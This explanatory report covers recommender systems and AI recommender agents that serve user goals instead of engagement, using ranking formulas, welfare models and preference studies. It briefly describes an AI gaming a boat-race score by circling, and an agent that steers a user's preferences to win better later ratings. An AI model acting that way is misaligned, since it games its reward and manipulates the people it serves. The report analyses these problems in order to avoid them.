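# Designing AI recommender agents that serve user goals rather than engagement

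## What a recommender agent is and what it optimises

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a set too large for them to look through. Such systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube and the products on a shop's front page. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a query, so they can suggest things people do not know exist. A recommender agent is an AI system, usually a language model with a memory and access to other software, that suggests people, resources or actions to its user and may carry out those actions. It might find a possible co-author, draft the first message and put a call in the calendar.

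Both need a target, a quantity that the developer tries to increase. On most big platforms the target is mainly engagement, meaning observable use of the product, such as clicks, replies, minutes spent and return visits. In this report, a user goal is an outcome the user is trying to bring about and would still affirm on reflection, such as finishing a degree or finding a flat they can afford. Engagement is at best a proxy for such goals, a quantity that developers measure and optimise in their place. The design problem is to build an agent that advances the user's goals even though the field's methods, and much of its revenue, developed around engagement.

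### The conventional recommender

Most commercial recommenders work in roughly the same way, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes in simplified form. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. The system then gathers candidates, predicts how the user would react to each one, and ranks them by a weighted sum of those predictions.

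A platform may hold billions of items and cannot examine them all each time someone opens the app, so it gathers candidates with a fast, rough filter that cuts the pool to between a few hundred and a few thousand. A current example is the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter. X published the feed's code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In the May update of its documentation, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the network. To find posts from the rest of the network, a model turns the user's history into one list of numbers and every post into another, then retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's.

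X's model then estimates the probability of fifteen reactions to each candidate, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause over the post, a block and a report. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that such models use records of how similar users reacted to similar posts. By his estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Individual predictions are still weak. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The models are much better at finding what will hold a large audience or a particular niche.

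The last step turns the predictions into one number per item:

score(user, item) = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ(user, item)

Here rₖ is the predicted probability of reaction *k*, or the predicted amount if the reaction is measured as a quantity, such as minutes watched. The weight wₖ sets how much that reaction counts. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list, often after a pass that stops one author or topic from filling the page.

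TikTok's version combines probabilities and amounts in this way. The New York Times reported a simplified formula from an internal document, which Gizmodo Australia reproduced. The formula multiplies the chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time, each by a value, then adds the results. The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets the multipliers as what each reaction is worth to the company, which seems natural.

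A recommender can learn its predictions from data, but someone has to choose how much weight each predicted action gets. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare as thirty likes. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5, having found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that Twitter kept these weights outside its code because it changed them so often. Weights can also be negative, as when X subtracts from a post's score for a predicted block, mute or report.

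A full ranking algorithm often adds hundreds of terms and adjustments to this core formula, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The paper also distinguishes four things that people may mean by a platform's objective. The first is the ranking formula itself. The second is the set of measurements used to decide whether a new feature launches, typically after an experiment of one or two weeks. The third is a team's goals for six to twelve months, which it checks against a group of users who did not receive the new features. The fourth, at the top level, is company-wide figures such as revenue or the number of daily users, which is a measure of retention (the share of users still using a product after a given time). A company could remove clicks from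 its formula and still optimise for them by repeatedly launching whichever version of the formula brought in the most clicks.

### What changes with a language-model agent

Lena, an invented user, is a hydrologist with six free hours a week. She wants to submit a paper on flood forecasting by June but has no statistician to work on it with her. A conventional feed gives her nowhere to enter any of this. It records her clicks, and if she has spent the winter reading about a feud in her field, those clicks are evidence for showing her more about it. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual platform profile as a set of numbers inside a model, which the user can neither read nor directly correct. Buttons such as "less of this" affect the profile only indirectly.

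Lena can describe her situation to an agent in two written sentences, and add that she has no time for calls before Thursday and doesn't want anyone who charges. The agent can remember this, and she can revise it when the deadline moves.

The larger change is in what the system can do with the information. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, models an agentic recommender as taking turns in which it reads the user's message and the results of any earlier searches, consults its stored profile and memory, and picks an action from a set. A conventional ranker can in effect only show a list, while an agent can also ask a question, search the web or a database, apply a constraint, explain a trade-off, or make a booking. To do this, the language model depends on surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, permissions and feedback. *Code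 as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the harness.

For Lena, the agent might first ask whether she needs someone for the whole analysis or only for the treatment of extreme values. If she says the latter, it searches recent papers on the statistics of rare floods, drops authors who have shown no interest in joint work, checks the rest against her deadline, and suggests two people with a reason for each. Once she picks one, it drafts the message and waits for her approval before sending it.

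Little of the existing work goes that far. Lin and colleagues stress that systems vary widely in autonomy and that many still end with a ranked list. They also allow for agents that work alongside a conventional recommender, which can reintroduce engagement as a target. Suppose Lena's agent asks a professional network for statisticians and the network ranks its members by predicted engagement. The agent then starts from a shortlist based on engagement, however well it understands her. The agent's own training also has a target, and a developer can build an agent that understands Lena's goal well but still tune it to prolong her conversations.

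### The parties and their interests

Four parties have a stake in what the agent suggests: the user, the developer, whoever pays, and the person or seller that the agent recommends. Sometimes one party fills two of these roles, as when the user pays a subscription. (Stray and colleagues also count people who never touch the product but live with its effects.)

Their interests overlap a good deal. If the agent finds Lena a capable co-author, she is likely to use it again for her next project, and the statistician gets a publication. But their interests also conflict in fairly predictable ways. Once Lena has her statistician, she may not need the agent for months, which is a good result for her but a loss for a developer whose income depends on use. A company that sells statistical software gains if she buys a licence, even when a free package would do, and so does the developer if the company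 is paying for placement. Lena would be better off if the agent wrote to twenty candidates on her behalf, but each candidate has limited time and would prefer a few well-chosen requests a year to one every morning.

An ordinary feed has to strike a similar balance. *How TikTok reads your mind*, by the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, reports that the internal TikTok document lists four goals for the algorithm: "user value," "long-term user value," "creator value," and "platform value." Liu and colleagues observe that a place in an assistant's reply can matter more than a place in a long list, because the reply often contains only one or two options.

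### Two items for Lena

Suppose Lena opens a conventional feed, and two items compete for the top position. One is a quarrel between two research groups over a rival forecasting model. The other is a post by a statistician who works on extreme events and says she is open to joint work. The weights in the table are invented, with 1 for a click, 10 for a reply and 0.1 for each minute. The weight for a reply is modest compared with Twitter's formula, which gave a reply the weight of 54 likes. The predictions are also invented, but they are plausible, since people do join quarrels.

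| Reaction | Weight | Quarrel: prediction | Quarrel: points | Statistician: prediction | Statistician: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Minutes | 0.1 | 12 | 1.20 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 2.50 | | 0.82 |

The quarrel wins by a factor of three, although only the statistician's post does anything for the paper.

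Adjusting the weights, as Facebook did with reshares, cannot fix this while they all stay positive, because the quarrel has the higher prediction in every row. A large enough negative weight on minutes would reverse the order, and there is some case for one because Lena's free time is limited. If a thread like this took twelve minutes of it every day, it would use up 84 of her 360 minutes a week. But a blanket penalty on time would also push down the long technical article she needs to read.

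The score has no term for what Lena wants. Suppose the developer adds one, the probability that showing the item leads to joint work on the paper, and estimates it at 0.02 for the statistician's post and zero for the quarrel. The quarrel leads by 1.68, so the statistician's post moves ahead once the weight on joint work exceeds 1.68 / 0.02 = 84. Surely a co-author is worth more to Lena than 84 clicks, so the weight is easy to set. The probability is hard to estimate because collaborations are rare, take weeks to begin, and mostly begin by email, where the platform cannot see them. A model would therefore have very few examples to learn from.

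### How engagement became the usual target

Early recommender systems were designed for other goals. Amazon introduced the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, which suggested items that other buyers of the same product had also bought. Netflix followed in 2000 with a system that tried to predict how many stars out of five a customer would give a film, a rating that reflected the customer's deliberate judgement. In 2006 it released 100 million ratings from half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best improvement on its method. As late as 2010, Facebook still ordered its feed using a formula that its engineers had written by hand, based on the user's closeness to the poster and the item's type and age.

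Machine-learned predictions of engagement then took over within a few years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter and Instagram adopted them in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. Engagement was used partly because there is so much data on it. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on what people watched, even though the site also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, because the viewing records were larger by orders of magnitude. Engagement is also immediate, which is central to Narayanan's explanation. A company may well want satisfied users who are still there next year, but it has no good way to trace that outcome back to showing one post at one moment, whereas it can see immediately whether a user reacts to each post.

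Session length, engagement and return visits also matter for revenue because they represent attention that a company can sell to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Ranking by predicted engagement brings in more of that attention than a chronological feed does. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the experiment, caution that the ranking formulas for normal feeds in such comparisons include many terms besides engagement, so predicting engagement cannot explain the whole difference.

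Companies did notice when a measure went wrong. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, and reported fewer clicks at first but better retention in the long run. This was an improvement, but the new measure was still a record of behaviour. Services that don't sell advertising also have a reason to optimise for engagement. A subscription service has to keep its subscribers, and current designs struggle with outcomes months away, as Stray and colleagues note, so daily use is a convenient proxy there too.

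## Engagement as a measure of what people want

Broadly, engagement is any observable use of a product. Cunningham and colleagues narrow it to a user's actions on an item, including time spent on it. They count return visits separately, as retention, because these reflect a choice to open the product rather than a reaction to something in it. Satisfaction is what users say when asked about an item ("was this worth your time?") or the whole product. Value is the effect that using the product has on what the user is trying to achieve, whether or not anyone measures it.

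These can diverge within a day. Suppose Lena is looking for a statistician, but she opens the quarrel between the two research groups and reads it for twelve minutes, which is engagement. She comes back the next morning to see who has replied, which is retention. If a survey pops up, she gives the thread four out of five because it was entertaining, even though she still hasn't found a statistician.

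### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they choose. The idea appeals to people who build recommenders. Lena might say in a survey that she wants more long technical articles, but if she scrolls past every one, that is surely evidence too. She gives up nothing by answering the survey, but reading the articles takes time she could spend on something else.

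People can also leave, and engagement-ranked feeds retain them better than chronological ones do. Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In a test that Facebook documented in 2018, a partly chronological feed cut time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that such effects last for months or years. In *Ranking by engagement*, Cunningham (2023) argues that platforms care about engagement only because it raises retention. If the ranking mostly wasted people's time, one would expect them to leave.

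Asking people what they want is the natural alternative, but it has practical limits. Platforms put survey questions on only a small fraction of posts, so they train models to predict the missing answers. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Wording also matters, since "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers, and it is hard to get people to give ratings other than four or five out of five. Questions about the product as a whole are even less useful for everyday decisions, because most ranking changes affect the answers too little to detect. Users could state their preferences through settings, but on most platforms only a few percent do.

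People's tendency to keep default settings is also evidence against treating their choices as preferences. According to an internal Meta document from 2021 that later surfaced in a lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to switch the feature on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Most people may accept either default because they don't care about like counts, but similar indifference may explain much of what happens in a feed, where the next video often starts unless the user stops it.

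### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. To study the same problem on a platform, they model each user as two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate, who go through a stream of items together. The model has four parameters:

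- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while that self is still interested.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".
- *W* is what the user would gain by spending the time on something else.

When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to continue. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self behaves.

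A session therefore has two parts. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items the user is glad to be there and gains v̄ − W from each. The user then wants to stop, but carries on for as long as the items keep appealing to the impulsive self. This overrun lasts for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

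If expected welfare is below zero, the user never opens the app and both figures are zero.

Suppose Lena's feed starts with the invented values in the table's top row, with W set to 1. The platform then tries three changes.

| Feed | v̄ | q | p | Items she wants | Overrun | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
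| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

All three changes lengthen Lena's sessions from six items to nine, so a platform that tracks only session length can't tell them apart. She is much better off with the feed that holds her interest, but worse off than before with the other two. The moreish feed keeps her going after she has had enough. The padded feed spreads less value over more items, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

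Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. They also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it is about equally valuable.

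The model also reproduces the case of a heavy user who suddenly quits. If the platform raises p from 0.8 to 0.9 in the moreish feed, Lena's average session grows to 14 items and her welfare drops to 1. At about 0.91, her sessions average 15 items and her welfare falls to zero. Above that, she stops opening the app. Her sessions keep getting longer until she quits, so anyone tracking only session length would see steady improvement up to that point.

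Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because what hooks people is often what they enjoy. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + p, and q stays at 0.8. Lena's welfare is then 10 when p is zero and peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55. It then falls to zero when p is about 0.94, where her sessions average nearly 20 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to the peak.

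Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, so changing the business model would not be enough to remove it. They also judge users' happiness by the deliberate self's preferences and give no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys. A defender of revealed preference could object that an evening of gossip may be exactly what a tired person wants. The mathematics can't resolve that objection, or show how strongly real feeds make people want to keep scrolling.

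### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through both sets in mixed order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

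Users preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny difference. For political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The ranked political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

By people's own account, the ranking did about as well as showing them the latest posts, and somewhat worse on politics, so it did not fill their feeds with things they rejected. But Twitter's internal tests had found that the same kind of ranking got people to spend more time on the site. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, they should have preferred the ranked tweets by a wider margin.

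Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This suggests that people rated the tweets fairly honestly rather than giving answers that would make them look respectable. It also means that a feed built on stated preferences can have faults of its own. However, each person had only about twenty tweets to pick from, and the engagement ranking had supplied half of them.

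The Twitter audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues published the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, but its data describe the ranking of early 2023, which X has since replaced. A later experiment, described in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one redesigned to reduce the influence of extreme users. The redesigned feed ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower, and favoured posts likely to start a constructive exchange. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The redesigned feed exposed people to less toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much. The experiment measured responses over weeks of use, which the Twitter audit could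 not do because its participants rated twenty posts in one sitting.

### Paying for limits on one's own use

Someone who distrusts surveys can look at what people do when they are able to limit their own use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install a tracking app on their Android phones. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

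A randomly chosen part of the sample could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not lift it immediately. The researchers encouraged people to set limits in line with the screen time they had called ideal, but did not pay them to do so. 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The average participant would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. People don't normally pay to have fewer options, so this is hard to reconcile with the view that every minute on the phone reflects what its owner wants.

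Some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, were paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a 39% drop. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Part of people's use is therefore habit, meaning that using an app today increases how much they use it later.

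Allcott and colleagues then combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than the 22 minutes because unwanted use today builds a habit that leads to more use tomorrow. It is also less certain, because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the data five years later in *Digital addiction* and found that people differ widely. Self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the welfare loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American social media users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users,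 beyond anything they pay.

I think both sides of the revealed-preference argument can take something from this.

 

People who keep using a platform probably benefit a lot from it overall. But a ranking system raises engagement partly by prolonging sessions that would otherwise have ended, and the added minutes are likely to include those that people will pay to prevent.

The experiment has limitations. It took place early in the pandemic and used volunteers, although reweighting the sample to match the national population makes the estimate larger. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and a settings menu alone would probably have achieved less. Short-form video has also grown dramatically since 2020, which may have changed the kind and amount of addictive use. Paying people to cut back raised an index of well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by improving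 concentration, and had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

### What platforms learned from other signals

Platforms have tested for themselves whether engagement is enough. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms also give weight to quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every user, for instance as clickbait or spam. Facebook took several of these scores out of the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. The effect also reversed over time when YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have led both companies to the wrong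 decision.

Quality scores help because higher engagement often goes with lower quality. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms, in which lower-quality news got more engagement. The title calls this a "preference," but whether engagement shows what people want is in dispute.

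Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people want than others. Staff at the workshop reported that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or registering for an event, tend to predict long-term use better than quick reactions. Rare negative signals are useful too. Facebook trained a model on clicks of the "x" that dismisses a post. When it used the model in ranking, the share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

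Improving the ranking is better than removing it. In the 2020 experiment with largely chronological feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal feeds had used quality scores as well as predicted engagement.

Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2022, and much of it comes from leaked company documents that outsiders can't fully check. It covers what people see and how long they stay. Even large ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. More recently, researchers have tried to get closer to what users value. Some describe, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, their two-year collaboration with Meta staff on an experimental Facebook feed that responds to feedback from volunteers.

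### Whether long-term value is only retention

Facebook and YouTube both judged their quality scores by whether people used the product more in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues explain that by more "valuable" engagements they mean those that a formula designed to maximise retention would weight more heavily. A company that promises long-term value may therefore only be promising to keep its customers. Retention also shares some of the faults of engagement, since people may return out of habit, as the payment experiment suggests. It would also count as a failure if Lena stopped using the agent once it had found her a statistician.

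Retention still provides information that session length doesn't, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate act than scrolling to the next post. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the number of active users as a check. Suppose that users of the starting feed in the table differ in how good their alternatives are, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. With p at 0.5, everyone finds the app worth opening. At 0.8 only 58% do, and at 0.9 only 29%. The average session among those who remain grows from 6 items to 9 and then 14, which looks like success. But the average over everyone who used the app at the start falls from 6 to 5.25 and then to 4. Raising q to 0.875, which makes the feed interesting for longer, keeps all the users.

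But an app can retain users while serving them poorly. With p at 0.9, Lena, from the earlier example, still opens the app, although her welfare has fallen from 9 to 1. She returns because the app is slightly better than her alternatives, and her return doesn't show how much better it could be. Habit can bring her back even when the app is worse than those alternatives.

The sceptic is therefore right about retention on its own, but developers also have measures that can rise while use falls. One is a rating at the end of a session, although it comes too early to capture later effects. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI assistants trained on immediate ratings. Another measure is delayed endorsement, the user's judgement days or weeks later that a recommendation was worth having. In June, Lena could give the agent full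 marks for recommending the statistician, even if she had not opened the agent since March.

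## What counts as a user's goal

At 11 p.m., Lena opens a draft of her paper, closes it and asks her agent for something funny. She has told the agent she wants to submit the paper by June, but she has not worked on it for three weeks. A developer could design the agent to serve at least five different things at this moment.

| What the agent serves | Definition | Lena at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary want | What the user feels like having now | Comedy clips, for as long as she keeps watching |
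| Instruction | What the user asks the agent to do | Something funny |
| Stated goal | The outcome the user says they are working towards | The draft, or a message to a statistician |
| Endorsed preference | What the user would still want after thinking it over with the relevant facts | Probably a short laugh, then sleep, and an hour on the paper at the weekend |
| Welfare | What is good for the user, whether or not they agree | Sleep, or even giving up the paper if it is making her ill |

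*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws similar distinctions for AI in general. Instructions cause trouble when a system takes them literally. One AI system, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Lena's request has the same weakness. Taken literally, it is better satisfied by forty funny clips than by one, but she presumably doesn't want to stay up until two in the morning.

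Stated goals can go out of date. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that people often think of goals as strategies for pursuing something they value more deeply. Lena may have wanted the paper because it would help her get a permanent post. If she got one in February, she may have lost her reason for writing it without quite noticing, which would explain why she has avoided it for three weeks. But she might instead be dreading the section on extreme values, in which case she needs a statistician more than ever. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so the agent would have to ask her which is right.

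Endorsed preferences and welfare can differ because people adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. If three journals have rejected Lena's work, she may sincerely prefer to aim for a minor one, even if the paper deserves better.

### The argument for endorsed goals

The case for building an agent around endorsed goals rests on four premises:

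1. People have goals that outlast their impulses.
2. They can recognise these goals when they reflect.
3. An agent can keep track of them.
4. Acting on them respects a person more than following their clicks does.

There is good evidence that people have lasting goals. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. If one statistician turns Lena down, for example, she can look for another. But many goals are vague, and some take shape only as a person talks about them. The paper also cites experiments in which people's answers changed with how they were asked. People like a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than its mortality rate, although the two figures carry the same information. Similarly, if the agent asks Lena whether she would like a co-author, the question may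 make her want one.

An agent can work with a vague goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. "Publish something on floods this year" is therefore a goal, even though dozens of papers would satisfy it. The paper also counts the ability to reset one's goals as part of being in control. This suggests the agent should treat a rough goal as provisional and avoid steps that are hard to undo. For example, it could show Lena the work of two possible co-authors before it writes to either.

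The second premise is vulnerable because people can flatter themselves when they reflect. On a Sunday afternoon, Lena may say she wants long technical articles because she would like to be the kind of scientist who reads them. *Design Sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes an AI coach that would help people separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want". Waiting a few weeks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. People tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, and to persist with a project because they have already invested in it. After forty hours of calls with a statistician, Lena may call the collaboration worthwhile partly because she has already put in the time.

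However, reflection only has to be better evidence than impulse for the argument to hold, and the agent can check it against behaviour. Forethought sketches a recommender that combines ratings users give a few days later, what they are naturally drawn to, and occasional interviews. If Lena keeps asking for long articles and never opens them, the agent could ask whether she would prefer summaries.

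An agent will find some kinds of goals more easily than others, whatever methods it uses. A paper is easy to track because it has a deadline and a word count. An evening off has neither, so an agent that tracks goals may wrongly treat rest and play as lapses. An assistant that directed every free hour towards Lena's June deadline could well make her life worse than an ordinary feed does.

This objection applies to a narrow idea of goals, because people also endorse rest. On Friday, Lena may be glad she spent twenty minutes laughing on Thursday night. Forethought's imagined recommender resembles a thoughtful friend who can tell when someone needs to laugh and when they should look away from the screen. But people rarely list rest among their goals, so a developer would have to protect it by default, perhaps by not suggesting work in the evening unless the user wants it.

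The last premise concerns authority. Gabriel sees no clear reason to base what an agent ought to do on people's behaviour, since people choose badly for many reasons, including ignorance and addiction. A goal that a person endorses at least expresses her own judgement. But if the agent uses that judgement to override what she is asking for now, it may show her less respect.

### Paternalism and pushing back

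Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. If Lena asks for something funny and the agent sends her the draft, it is being paternalistic, even if it is right about her goals. Anthropic warns its Claude models against being needlessly preachy, paternalistic or condescending, according to a paraphrase of its guidance in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

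Much of the conflict goes away if the agent treats requests and suggestions differently. When Lena asks for something that mainly affects her, the agent should normally provide it. It can use her endorsed goals to decide what to bring up unprompted, such as the contents of a morning summary. It can also use them to fill in details she left open, for example by sending one clip without automatically starting another.

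Some users will want more resistance than this, and they can choose how much:

- **None:** the agent does what the user asks without comment.
- **Reminder:** it mentions the goal once, then does what the user asks.
- **Pause:** it waits ten minutes and asks the user to confirm.
- **Lock:** it refuses until the next day, but only for kinds of request that the user has listed in advance.

A lock that Lena has set herself is hard to call paternalistic. The phone users who limited their own screen time made a similar choice and were willing to give up money to keep the limits.

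A lock can still put a user's earlier decision in conflict with a later one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys her latest request, the lock is useless, but if she can never remove the lock, she has lost control of her diet. One compromise is to let her remove it at any time, with the change taking effect the next day. That delay seems acceptable for a burger but would not be for a message to her doctor.

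Developers are still responsible when they let users choose, because many people keep the default, as Meta saw with hidden like counts. The default should therefore be mild, with at most one reminder.

A user's welfare can set an outer limit on the goals an agent serves. Gabriel suggests that AI should not act against people's interests, and argues that people agree fairly widely on the core ones, such as health and security. This limit would justify refusing to help a user injure herself, whichever setting she had chosen, but not judging whether her aims are worthwhile. Some philosophers think it irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass, but an agent built on that view would also have to judge whether flood forecasting is a worthwhile use of Lena's evenings.

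### When the agent changes its user's preferences

An agent that Lena talks to every day may change what she wants, including the preferences by which she judges it. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which each action can affect both the world and the person's preferences. The agent tries to maximise:

total score = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, aₜ is the agent's action, and R_θ is the score a person with preferences θ would give that step. Most training methods assume θ is fixed. If it can change, the developer has to decide which version of the person's preferences to use for scoring.

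In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would initially score exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If we score each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so showing him the theories beats leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

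In a less dramatic case, suppose the agent could steer Lena away from the paper and towards writing a newsletter for the public, and that her preferences would change only if it did so. The invented scores show how she would rate each option before and after the change.

| What the agent does | Score from Lena now | Score from a Lena who prefers the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Helps with the paper | 8 | −2 |
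| Steers her to the newsletter | −6 | 9 |

If her later self does the scoring, steering scores higher, 9 to 8, because it has changed her into someone who approves of it. This is a serious weakness in delayed endorsement, since an agent can earn a better rating in June either by helping the user more or by changing her.

If the agent scores outcomes by Lena's present preferences, it helps with the paper. But it would keep pushing the paper even if she later lost interest for good reasons of her own. Serving someone's earlier preferences can also make them miserable later. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

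Another option is for the agent to serve the preferences Lena would have developed without it. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, and an agent held to them couldn't help her improve on them, as a good teacher might. Making the agent consider only the next step isn't enough either, because clickbait works immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. The agent may act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the options that pass, it picks one that no alternative could improve on for one version without being worse for another. In Lena's table, both active options fail, so the agent does nothing. If it could also find her an editor, which the present Lena scores at 3 and the newsletter-writing Lena at 4, the rule would allow that. The rule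 is useful when the possible versions of a person agree on something, but often they don't. Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably recommend inaction in many real cases.

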